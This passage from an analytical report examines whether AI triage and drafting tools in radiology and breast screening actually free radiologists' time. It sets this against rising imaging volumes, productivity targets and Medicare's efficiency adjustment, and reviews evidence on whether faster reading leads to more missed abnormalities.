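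Sorting can still help a programme that cannot find enough readers. But it will not free half of a hospital's breast radiologists' time, and if managers cut staff or add work because they expect it to, the radiologists will have less time per mammogram than before.

### The case for uneven attention

The best argument for sorting is that giving every examination equal attention wastes most of a radiologist's effort. In PRAIM, radiologists who had the AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that it had tagged as normal. If both readings of each examination took the mean of 39 seconds, they spent about 170 hours per cancer found, compared with about four hours per cancer across all the examinations in the AI group. They also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged as normal, or 95 for each cancer found, so almost all of these women went through worry and further tests without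 benefit.

Larger datasets show the same concentration. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that only 1.8% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had detected were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. Such cancers were about 130 times as common in the other 30%, so a second reader's time is much more useful there. In RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, Andreas Lauritzen describes AI as freeing radiologists to focus on high-risk screenings and on women who need further tests.

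The score may also improve the reading. Hernström and colleagues showed it to radiologists to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should be less ready to recall a woman for a doubtful shadow if they know that cancer is very rare at her score, and should look harder if they know it is common. The trial's results fit this idea, since 30.5% of women recalled with AI had cancer, compared with 25.5% of those recalled without it. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-scoring group, so they were not simply following the score.

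Some researchers would leave the least suspicious mammograms unread. Eisemann and colleagues modelled this for PRAIM. Reads would fall by 56.7%, recalls would be 15.0% lower than with standard double reading, and detection would be 16.7% higher, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists also read those mammograms. In the Spanish trial, radiologists read about a third of the examinations and found 15% more cancers, but recalls also rose by almost 15%. Hovda and colleagues think current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act allow AI to replace at most one reader, because they understand the Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care.

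### When a low score is wrong

All of this depends on the AI rarely giving a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer. The Norwegian 1.8% covers only cancers that radiologists found at screening. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which used a sample with a high proportion of cancers, examinations scored 1 to 5 included 1.6% of the cancers found at screening but 24.3% of the interval cancers. A low score is therefore weaker reassurance than the 1.6% suggests. However, the 24.3% does not mean that AI sorting would have caused a quarter of the interval cancers to be missed, because two radiologists had also passed those mammograms and some of the cancers were probably not yet visible.

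The AI can also lack information that a radiologist has. Vejborg reports 14 cancers among 53,438 Danish examinations with low AI scores. All 14 were new or changed abnormalities, which radiologists could recognise by comparing them with earlier mammograms that the software did not have. Giving the software those images might not solve the problem. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which earlier images made no significant difference to the AI's accuracy. Leaving about 70% of those examinations unread would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

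Some cancers may be harder for the software to detect than others. In MASAI, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI than without it (31 compared with 40), although they found more of most other kinds. Lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite earlier work in which these cancers did not receive lower scores.

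The choice of cut-off matters too. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British paper, modelled one sorting rule that cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that double reading had found, and another that cut it by 37% and missed none. A cut-off may stop working after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an older version of Transpara gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and a newer one to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but the change shows that the same score can mean different things in different versions. When hospitals ran the Google system on new patients, its scores had shifted enough that the researchers had to reset the cut-off.

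### What readers do with a normal tag

A wrong low score does no harm if the radiologist still finds the cancer. PRAIM allows a rough test of whether radiologists do, because the software also scored the examinations in the group without AI. In that group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations the software rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the group with AI, the rate was 0.13 per 1,000, a little over half as high.

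Radiologists may have looked less carefully once they had seen the tag, but the counts are small and chance could just about explain a difference of this size. Selection could also explain it, since radiologists who were unsure about a tagged mammogram may have preferred to read it in the viewer with better tools, which would put it in the other group. Among women whose mammograms the AI rated normal, radiologists recalled 1.2% in the group with AI and 1.1% in the group without, so the tag does not seem to have made them more willing to dismiss a doubtful finding.

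MASAI could have given a clearer answer because it assigned AI at random. But the researchers did not run the software on the control group's mammograms, so there is no way to compare how many cancers radiologists found at the same low scores with and without AI. The question matters more in Sweden and Denmark than in Germany. A German radiologist may spend 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram, which may or may not be long enough for a real check, but a colleague reads it too.

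## Rising volumes, productivity targets and the time saved

The argument's second premise is that radiologists spend the time AI saves reading more studies. A department with steady imaging volumes could let them keep that time, but volumes are rising in Britain and the United States.

### More scans for each radiologist

English hospitals carried out 5.9% more imaging in the financial year 2024/25 than the year before. Complex scans such as CT and MRI, which radiologists report almost entirely themselves, rose by 9%. The number of full-time-equivalent consultant radiologists in the UK grew by 4.3% from 2024 to 2025. These figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every department replied.

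The gap is smaller over a longer period, but it adds up. Between 2020 and 2025, complex scans increased by an average of 5.9% a year and the number of consultants by 3.9%, so there were about 10% more complex scans per consultant by 2025. The College, which campaigns for more training posts, puts the current shortage at 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants.

A count of studies understates the growth in work because complex scans rose from 22% of all scans in 2019 to 28% in the latest figures. If an X-ray takes 2 minutes and a complex scan takes 12, as in the earlier hypothetical department, that shift alone raises the average from 4.2 to 4.8 minutes per study, or 14% more work for the same number of studies. The count also doesn't reflect any increase in the number of images per study.

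Clinical directors, the radiologists who run the departments, estimate that their own staff report 62% of CT scans within contracted hours and 10% as paid overtime, and that teleradiology companies report the other 28%. Outsourcing spreads the work less than it seems to, because about three in ten NHS consultants also work part-time for these companies. The College suspects that hospitals tend to outsource the simpler scans, which would leave their own radiologists with the harder ones.

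The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, from 34,328 to 38,306. The number per 100,000 people rose only slightly, from 11.1 to 11.5, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) cites a near doubling of CT, MRI and other cross-sectional studies over the past decade, or roughly 7% a year, compared with about 1% a year for radiologists.

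The best-known American projections look less alarming. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) reports that the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body in Virginia, started from the 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients. Their number is projected to grow by 20.9% by 2055 if radiologists keep leaving the profession at the rate seen since the pandemic. Diagnostic Imaging's *Forecasting Supply and Demand in Radiology in 2055* puts growth at 29.2% if departures fall back to the pre-pandemic rate. The Institute expects 25% more CT scans, 18% more X-rays and 17% more MRI scans. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* interprets these figures to mean that the shortage would stay about as bad as it is now.

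That result depends on the assumption that imaging rates stay at their 2022 levels, so projected demand grows only because the population grows and ages, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*. If doctors keep ordering more scans per patient, as they have in English emergency departments, demand will exceed the projection. CT scans from those departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while attendances per head stayed level. Some American radiologists also doubt that anyone can forecast their numbers 30 years ahead, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*.

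### How a target becomes a number of seconds

American practices commonly measure productivity in work relative value units (work RVUs), the scores Medicare gives each service for the physician's work. Medicare scores practice costs and malpractice insurance separately. For 2027 it proposed 1.00 work RVUs for a CT scan of the arm without contrast dye and 1.17 for an MRI scan of the arteries in the head. An employer can add up a radiologist's work RVUs over a year and set a minimum, or pay a bonus above some level. The score for a scan does not depend on how long the radiologist spent on it.

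Pay per study works in much the same way, except that it rewards speed on every report, whereas a turnaround limit puts pressure on radiologists only when the queue is long. England aims to report every study within 28 days, while Northern Ireland aims for two days and misses that target for 23% of tests. A teleradiology contract can combine a fee for each report with a deadline for returning it.

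NHS England wants productivity to improve by 1.9% a year. At Northwestern, reporting an X-ray took an average of 189 seconds without an AI draft and 160 seconds with one. If radiologists met the target entirely by reporting faster, nine years of improvement would use up a saving of that size, leaving none of it for checking. Departments can also meet the target in other ways. Of the clinical directors who had brought in more support staff or moved tasks to other staff, 70% said it had raised productivity.

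### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

In 2026 Medicare cut the work RVUs of most services by 2.5%, which CMS, the agency that runs the programme, called an efficiency adjustment. CMS reasoned that services take less work as physicians gain experience and technology and operations improve, according to McDermott+'s *A Halloween “treat*. AuntMinnie's *Imaging societies sound off on CMS MPFS final rule for 2026* reports that CMS named the interpretation of diagnostic images as an example.

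CMS calculated the 2.5% by adding up five years of the productivity figure in the Medicare Economic Index, a measure of the cost of running a medical practice, not by timing radiologists. It applied the total to about 7,700 billing codes but exempted services that physicians bill by time. A radiologist with no AI therefore takes the same cut as one whose reports arrive already drafted. CMS also cut 2.5% from its official estimate of how long each service takes. Dozens of physicians' organisations objected, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment* reports.

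A radiologist whose annual target is a fixed number of work RVUs would have to read 2.6% more studies to reach it after a 2.5% cut. In the same working hours, the time per study would fall from 189 seconds to 184. The change is small, but CMS plans to repeat the adjustment every three years, and two more cuts of the same size, in 2029 and 2032, would reduce the time to 175 seconds. The next cut could be larger, since newer data would have given 3.6% instead of 2.5% for 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). An employer could also lower its targets to match, and then the cut would create no time pressure.

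The proposed rules for 2027 keep the adjustment and do not add a second cut. CMS only corrected a small number of codes whose new values were based on scores from before the change, according to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026). The proposal would also reduce the credit radiologists receive for scanning the arteries of the head and neck together without contrast dye. They currently bill for two examinations, which would be worth 2.34 work RVUs at the proposed values. A new combined code would be worth 1.77, or 24% less. Some of that reduction may be fair, since the work of reading the two examinations probably overlaps somewhat.

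The final rule, published on 4 November 2026, lowers Medicare's payment rates for most physicians by 2.31%. According to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), the cut comes mostly from the expiry of a one-year increase that Congress had funded. It reduces the dollars paid per RVU without changing how many RVUs a radiologist earns for a scan. A practice would lose income and might respond by raising targets. For radiology, however, CMS estimated in July that its other proposed changes would add about 2%, which would offset most of the loss.

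### When the target overtakes the tool

A productivity target can quickly use up the time that AI saves. In seven hours of reading (25,200 seconds), a radiologist can report about 133 X-rays at 189 seconds each without the tool, or about 158 at 160 seconds each with it. If the department sets a target of 158, the whole saving goes into volume. If it sets a target of 175, the radiologist has 144 seconds per X-ray, which is 45 seconds less than before the tool arrived and 16 less than they need with it.

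The radiologist can make up the difference by staying late. Reporting 175 X-rays at 160 seconds each takes 7 hours 47 minutes. Otherwise, they have to save 16 seconds per X-ray by spending less time editing the draft or looking at the images.

Even a target of 158 may be too high, because 160 seconds per X-ray is only an estimate. If the tool saves only 8 seconds, the low end of Northwestern's margin of error, each X-ray takes 181 seconds and a radiologist would need almost eight hours to read 158 properly. If radiologists hurried to finish on time, the department would have no obvious way to notice its mistake, because the logged times would match the 160 seconds that managers expected.

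A single target for all radiologists is also a problem because some save much less time than others. At Erasmus, the time for a chest CT fell by 14.6% overall but by only 2.6% for general radiologists. A target raised to match the overall figure would require 17% more scans. Chest specialists, who saved much more, could manage that with time to spare, but general radiologists would have about 12% less time per scan than they needed.

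### Three ways to use a saving

Suppose a department has ten radiologists who each spend seven hours a day reading X-rays, and a drafting tool cuts the time per X-ray from 189 to 160 seconds. The table compares three ways to use the time saved.

| | Radiologists | X-rays a day | X-rays for each radiologist | Seconds available for each X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1,333 | 133 | 189 |
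| More studies | 10 | 1,575 | 158 | 160 |
| Fewer staff | 8.5 | 1,333 | 158 | 160 |
| More time per study | 10 | 1,333 | 133 | 189, of which 29 are spare |

Reading more studies and employing fewer staff have very different effects on patients and the budget, but both leave the radiologist with 158 X-rays to report and no spare time. Only the option in the last row leaves time for additional checking, and the radiologist is not obliged to use it that way.

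Radiologists could also spend the saved time on work other than reporting. British consultants spend 48% of their time on reporting, so a tool that cut all of it by 15.5% would free about three hours of a 42-hour week. But the time they spend in meetings where specialists from several fields discuss patients has grown from about 4 hours a week in 2015 to 6.4 in 2025, an increase equal to most of that saving. The saving would be smaller in Norwegian breast screening, where replacing one of two readers with AI would free about 19 minutes of a radiologist's day.

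Managers have strong financial reasons to choose volume. The NHS spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff to get scans reported. A hospital that uses its radiologists' saved time to bring outsourced scans back in-house will see the benefit in its accounts, but it will find the value of longer checks much harder to measure. Recruitment freezes, which affected 38% of departments in 2025, can leave a department with fewer staff without anyone deciding on it, if radiologists who leave aren't replaced.

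### A forecast of a third fewer hours

Langlotz predicts that within five years AI will reduce the hours radiologists need to work for a given volume of imaging by 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%. The model covers the whole job. It divides radiologists' time into tasks, with about two-thirds going to performing and interpreting studies, and estimates how 15 uses of AI would affect each task.

For X-rays, the model assumes that software will take 40% of studies away from radiologists entirely, that drafts will cut the time for the rest by 20%, and that marks will cut it by a further 5%. It also assumes that triage, suggested diagnoses and summaries of the patient's history will each save another 1% or 2%, while unrequested measurements will add 2%. The model multiplies these effects together to get a 55% reduction in the time radiologists spend interpreting X-rays. If software took no studies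 away, the reduction would be 26%.

Much of the forecast therefore depends on X-rays and mammograms that no radiologist would read or sign, and Langlotz expects resistance to that. Langlotz extrapolated the 20% figure for drafts, which covers every kind of scan, from a 15% gain on X-rays. Many of the other figures are Langlotz's own judgment because nobody has measured the effect. The model also leaves out the time radiologists would spend overseeing the AI. Langlotz says the projected effects are probably the upper end of what will happen, since few organisations will adopt every tool.

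Langlotz expects growth in imaging to more than offset the hours saved over the same five years, and so doubts that radiologists will lose their jobs. But growth may not be fast enough. Volumes would have to rise by 49% to offset a 33% saving, which would take almost six years if all imaging kept growing at the 7% a year seen for cross-sectional studies. At the same rate, offsetting a 14% saving, the low end of the forecast, would take a little over two years. If each person kept having as many scans as in 2022, as the Neiman Institute assumes, growth would not offset the saving by 2055.

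The model doesn't show that rising volumes will use up the time saved, although past experience makes it plausible. Langlotz compares AI to the digital picture archive, which made radiologists much more productive without reducing the need for them, but also expects AI to improve their working lives by flattening the growth in their workload. That would require radiologists to keep some of the time saved.

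### What departments have done with the time

Northwestern researchers estimated that the same X-rays would have needed roughly 79 shifts without the drafts and 67 with them, according to Morton in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. These figures match a calculation using the average time per X-ray, 11,980 X-rays and eight-hour shifts, which gives a saving of about 98 hours. Morton also quotes a net saving of just over 63 hours, which would be about eight shifts rather than twelve.

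Either way, this figure is calculated from the seconds saved, not from a count of shifts the hospital removed from its rota. The time was saved in half-minutes spread over several months and many radiologists, so it would be hard to use it to cancel a shift. A radiologist could more easily use it to read a few more X-rays or finish slightly earlier. Erasmus's estimate that its tool would free half a radiologist's post is the same kind of calculation.

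In the British census, 13% of clinical directors whose departments use AI to interpret images said it had reduced workload, 15% said it had increased it, and almost three-quarters saw no change. Among departments that use AI drafting tools, 24% reported a reduction, but only 11% of departments use these tools, so those reporting a reduction make up less than 3% of all departments. In Northern Ireland, every hospital uses AI, and no director had noticed any effect on workload.

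"No change" could mean that the tool saved no time, or that it saved time that was then filled with other work. The census gives some slight evidence for the second explanation. Of directors whose departments had brought in AI, 28% said it had raised productivity, a larger share than reported a lower workload for any single use of AI. This would fit with departments using the saved time to produce more reports. However, the questions covered different groups of departments, and directors were giving impressions of the previous year, when some of the tools were new.

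AI can also increase the number of scans waiting to be read. Software helps acquire images in 41% of departments, and more of these departments' directors reported a heavier workload than a lighter one. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that radiologists may be receiving more scans because scanners are faster.

Burnout could also indicate where the saved time has gone, but the evidence is weak. In the census, 98% of directors were concerned about morale, stress and burnout, but this figure doesn't separate departments with AI from those without it. The evidence on imaging AI in Bang's review is too uncertain to show whether the tools reduce burnout. Comparing burnout rates between radiologists who use AI and those who don't wouldn't settle the question either, because the most overstretched departments may be the most likely to buy the tools.

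Rosters, payroll records and written targets from before and after a department adopted an AI tool could show more directly whether its radiologists went home earlier, reported more studies in the same hours, or had fewer colleagues. The staffing conversions and the census do not include this information. The second premise is a reasonable expectation, given rising demand and the incentives on managers, but these sources provide no direct evidence that targets went up because AI had saved time.

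### Why more volume can be a good thing

Many patients would be better off if radiologists used the saved time to read more scans, because a careful check on one scan is worth less if it leaves another patient's scan unread for weeks. More than a million studies in 2024/25 missed the 28-day reporting target, including nearly half a million complex ones. Four-fifths of clinical directors knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. One director described late reports that showed cancers spreading. In some settings, each month's delay in treating cancer can raise the risk of death by about 10%.

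This is a good reason to use AI to clear a backlog, but it applies to only some of the added volume. The College itself believes that doctors request too many scans that don't help the patient. In the United States, Neiman Institute research attributes part of the growth to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits (Radiology Business, *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology*). Reading these scans faster brings little benefit to outweigh any loss of care in reading the others.

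Shorter waits also depend on leaving some of the saved time free. In the queue that Thompson and colleagues modelled, radiologists were busy for about 95% of working hours and the average wait was about 35 minutes. If every reading took 15.5% less time and the number of scans stayed the same, radiologists would be busy for about 80% of working hours, and the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about six minutes. If the number of scans then rose by 18%, radiologists would be as busy as before, with less time for each scan, and the average wait would return to about half an hour.

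## Whether faster reading misses more

When radiologists spend the time that AI saves on reading more scans, they spend less time on each one. The argument's third premise is that radiologists then check less. This harms patients if it leads radiologists to miss more. Most of the evidence comes from radiologists reading without AI.

### From first glance to decision

Radiologists form an impression of an image before they look closely at any part of it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews work in which Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes. The radiologists still classified about 70% correctly, and were almost perfect with unlimited time. In later experiments by Evans and colleagues, radiologists who saw a mammogram for two seconds or less could tell normal from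 abnormal better than chance, but could not point to the abnormality.

Radiologists have to search an image to find an abnormality. Their eyes move about four times a second and take in only a small area at each pause. When Carmody and colleagues showed chest X-rays for 0.3 seconds, detection fell by half if the nodule was five degrees (roughly the width of three fingers at arm's length) from where the reader was looking.

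Once radiologists look near an abnormality, they have to recognise that it differs from its surroundings and then decide what it is. For the patient with the suspected pneumothorax, that might mean noticing a faint line near the top of the lung and deciding it is the edge of the lung and not a fold of skin.

Radiologists also have to decide when to stop searching, a point that Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) call the quitting threshold in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. In an eye-tracking experiment on chest CT described by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists searched an average of 26.7% of the lung in 3 minutes 16 seconds. They chose well where to search, since those areas contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, depending on the reader. Even so, radiologists who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules.

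A radiologist who stops early may not know what they have skipped. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people searched a picture of an ordinary scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

### Misses that the radiologist looked at

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine used eye tracking to sort the lung nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays. They called a miss a search error if the reader's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if it stayed within that distance for less than 0.6 seconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

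Less time should increase search errors most directly, because the radiologist stops before reaching the abnormality. It could also increase recognition errors by shortening each pause. More searching would not have prevented the decision errors, although some of those radiologists might have changed their minds if they had compared the spot with an earlier scan.

The 0.6-second limit is only a rough guide to what the reader was thinking. Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a chest CT scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty did not notice the gorilla, although their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average. The mix of errors also varies with the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are less common on chest CT than on chest X-rays, and readers viewing a virtual fly-through of the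 colon make almost no search errors.

Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, examined 254 errors in reports, mostly on CT and MRI scans of the head, neck and spine. Radiologists had overlooked the abnormality in three-quarters of these cases and misinterpreted it in the rest. They read an average of 6.0 studies an hour on shifts when they overlooked something and 5.0 on shifts when they misinterpreted something. The paper did not include error-free shifts for comparison, so it cannot show that faster reading causes more errors, but the difference fits the idea that hurried radiologists mainly fail to see things.

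### A simple search curve

A simple formula illustrates why losing the same number of seconds can matter more on some studies than others. Suppose the chance of finding an abnormality within *t* seconds is

P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/20)

This is an illustration, and the 20 was not measured in radiologists. The formula assumes that a reader who has not yet found the abnormality has the same chance, about 5%, of finding it in each further second. The last column of the table assumes that half of all abnormalities are obvious at first glance and that the rest follow the curve.

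| Search time | Found, on the simple curve | Found, if half are obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from 60 to 40 seconds | 95% falls to 86% | 98% falls to 93% |
| Cut from 30 to 16 seconds | 78% falls to 55% | 89% falls to 78% |

The cut from 30 to 16 seconds is smaller than the 20-second cut but adds more misses. On the simple curve, the share missed is exp(−*t*/20), so losing 20 seconds multiplies the misses by 2.7 and losing 14 seconds doubles them, whatever the starting time. But a reader who starts at 30 seconds already misses 22%, and doubling raises that to about 45%, while the 20-second cut raises the share missed from 5% to about 14%.

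The curve doesn't account for how much abnormalities vary, from those anyone would see at once to those no amount of looking would reveal. Radiologists search the likeliest places first, so the last few seconds may be worth less than the formula implies, and AI marks could change the search order. The curve also leaves out decision errors and false positives. Most importantly, it treats time as imposed on the reader, whereas radiologists usually decide which studies to read quickly.

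### CT scans at twice the usual speed

Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) set the reporting speed for five experienced radiologists at a teaching hospital in New Jersey. They first measured the radiologists' usual speed on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at that speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast.

The five radiologists made six major misses in 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five missed more at double speed. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. If the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points.

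The radiologists knew they were reading under time pressure, and nobody's treatment depended on the result. They also had no chance to adapt. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* mentions that radiologists under pressure might compensate by, for example, setting a complex scan aside until they are less tired. In a 2015 interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger experiment at several hospitals, with scans more like an average workload.

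Despite its small size, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the larger studies, because the researchers set the reading speed. However, it tested only one faster speed, and halving the time for a scan is a much larger change than the reductions of about 15% that Northwestern and Erasmus reported with AI.

### Busy shifts

Large sets of hospital records can show whether errors are more common when radiologists are busy, but they must be interpreted carefully. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* reports 4,294 major errors in 2.9 million examinations read by a teleradiology company. Shifts with an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 across all shifts.

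This result could arise even if busy radiologists made no more mistakes per examination, so it isn't strong evidence that they do. If every examination carried the same risk, a shift with 200 examinations would be about ten times as likely to contain an error as a shift with 20. The number of examinations per shift varied widely, with a standard deviation of 60, so a constant risk per examination would make the shifts with errors average about 120 examinations, almost exactly what the researchers found.

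The same paper's result on fatigue is harder to explain away. Errors occurred an average of nine hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. If radiologists read and made errors at a steady rate, the average would fall near the middle of the shift, which is only six hours into a 12-hour shift. Either they became less accurate as the shift went on or they read most of their scans late in the shift.

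*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 250,000 CT and MRI examinations at an American academic hospital. The department found 1.34 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts with 19 or fewer examinations, 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28, and 2.60 on shifts with 29 or more.

The error rates nearly double, but volume may not explain all of the increase. The researchers searched for the cut-offs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They did not adjust for the difficulty of the examinations or the length of the shift, so 40 examinations counted the same whether the radiologist read them in six hours or twelve. If busy shifts contain more simple scans, as the researchers suspect, the true effect of volume could be larger. To find errors, they relied on corrected reports and a small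 random sample of examinations that colleagues reviewed. They found 2.36 errors per 1,000 overall but cite major error rates of 2–6% elsewhere, so the department probably found only a small share of its errors.

### Long sessions

A third group of papers follows the same radiologists through a session, during which they usually speed up. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) covers 5,191 CT scans of the colon read by seven radiologists at two British hospitals. The radiologists found confirmed polyps or cancers in 12.3% of the scans they read first each day, but in 7.6% of those they read fifth or later. The odds of finding one fell by 7% with each further scan.

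Speed can't fully explain the decline. Detection fell over the day at both hospitals, but the average time for a normal scan fell at one and stayed the same at the other. Tiredness or boredom could reduce detection even if radiologists don't read faster. Radiologists at both hospitals normally read scans in date order, but if they sometimes read urgent ones first, the early scans would have contained more disease.

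The largest datasets come from breast screening. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues analysed sessions in the Norwegian programme (*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, 2021), and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did the same in England.

| | Norway | England |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists | 1.07 million women, 360 readers |
| Part of the session | 10th to 150th mammogram | Start to 200th mammogram |
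| Reading time | Median fell from 35 to 23 seconds | Mean fell from 74 to 55 seconds |
| Cancers found | Fell from 4.0 to 3.7 per 1,000 readings | No significant change |
| False alarms | Fell from 5.4% to 4.3% of readings | Women recalled fell from 4.7% to 3.2% |

In Norway, sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, counting only cancers that at least one of the two readers found. Backmann and colleagues estimate that shorter reading times account for 17% of the fall in cancers found. Radiologists who have just seen a long run of normal mammograms may also expect the next one to be normal.

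Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers do not become less vigilant and should be free to work through long sessions. Unlike the Norwegian figures, their data include interval cancers, from the three years after screening. But the English and Norwegian results may differ less than they seem to. Over 100 mammograms, the English confidence interval runs from an 11% fall in the odds of finding a cancer to a 2% rise. The Norwegian fall over a similar number of mammograms was about 5%, well within that range.

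Both papers show that readers who speed up on their own lose much less sensitivity than would be expected from the search curve. If the curve described Norwegian mammograms, cutting reading time from 35 to 23 seconds would reduce detection by about 14 percentage points, five times the fall in sensitivity that Backmann and colleagues found. Readers also raised fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers became less willing to call a mammogram suspicious but no worse at telling cancers from normal breasts.

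Per 100,000 readings, the Norwegian figures amount to about 30 fewer cancers found and 1,100 fewer false alarms, though a second reader may still catch some of the missed cancers.

Laboratory results are less reassuring about long sessions when readers cannot set their own pace. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes a re-analysis of five datasets from earlier experiments. Sensitivity fell during the session in two of them. Performance changed most in a set of 100 chest CT scans where the experimenters had limited the time per scan.

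### Nights, breaks and interruptions

Evidence on night work is mixed. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, found significantly more major errors in teleradiology studies read overnight. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior radiologists corrected 25.1% of the emergency reports that junior colleagues wrote during the day and 21.9% of those they wrote at night. That difference could be due to chance, and the paper covers only 14 junior radiologists. Researchers studying night shifts also cannot easily separate the effects of tiredness from differences in the types of patients who need scans at night.

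Tired readers can also raise more false alarms. The Hospitalist describes a paper on three-dimensional mammograms in which less experienced radiologists recalled more women without cancer later in the day. The researchers suggest these radiologists compensated for fatigue by recalling anything doubtful. In *Take a break*, breaks during a two-hour session reduced fatigue but did not significantly change accuracy, perhaps because the readers were experienced and the session was short.

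*Attention Was All It Needed. Now It's Taking Ours* (Kim, 2026) cites observations of radiologists who were interrupted more than five times an hour. The interruptions took up 18% of their working time, and the radiologists caused almost 40% of the interruptions themselves. But an interruption doesn't necessarily lead to a miss. In *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, readers searching chest CT scans missed 1.82 nodules per lung when the experimenters interrupted them and 1.89 when they did not. Those readers could return to the scan afterward, whereas a radiologist with a growing queue might try to make up the lost time by reading the next scan faster.

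### Why errors can go with slow readings

Examinations with errors often take at least as long to read as those without, which would be surprising if hurry caused most errors. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, examinations with errors took an average of 16.3 minutes to read, compared with 14.8 for those without, even though the errors came on slightly busier shifts. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a smaller comparison in which CT reports with errors took 25.8 minutes and the others 25.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

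Hard scans take longer to read and are easier to get wrong, so neither result shows that reading more slowly causes errors. The difficulty of these scans can also hide any benefit of spending more time on them. A radiologist who spends 16 minutes on a difficult scan might have made more mistakes if they had spent only 12.

The reverse problem arises when researchers compare cancers that radiologists found with those they missed, because a radiologist who finds something takes time to examine and score it. In a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography, the median reading time was about 150 seconds when a radiologist found a cancer, 78 seconds for missed cancers and 76 seconds for normal examinations (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023, *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*).

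The study also included 28 star-shaped cancers that were detected only on tomosynthesis and that one of the two radiologists had missed. Reviewers later judged that the radiologists could have found all of them. Thirteen of the 28 missed readings were faster than the median for normal examinations. This doesn't suggest carelessness, because half of all normal examinations are also faster than that median. The radiologists read these cancers at about their usual pace for a normal breast, probably because they noticed nothing that would have made them slow down.

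Obaro and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing how long each radiologist spent on scans they judged normal, since finding a polyp can't lengthen those readings. Radiologists who took longer found more polyps, although the effect was small and the study included only seven radiologists. The researchers recommend at least 20 minutes per scan.

A minimum reading time would suit some radiologists better than others. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* presents the case that specialists who know a type of study well can be both faster and more accurate. Eye tracking partly supports this, because experts learn which parts of an image they can safely ignore. The Norwegian tomosynthesis trial shows that speed is a poor guide to an individual reader's accuracy. Its two fastest readers on tomosynthesis spent a median of 36 to 46 seconds on normal examinations,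 but one found 93% of the cancers and the other found 59%, the highest and lowest rates among the eight radiologists. Each of the two had read fewer than 50 cancers, however.

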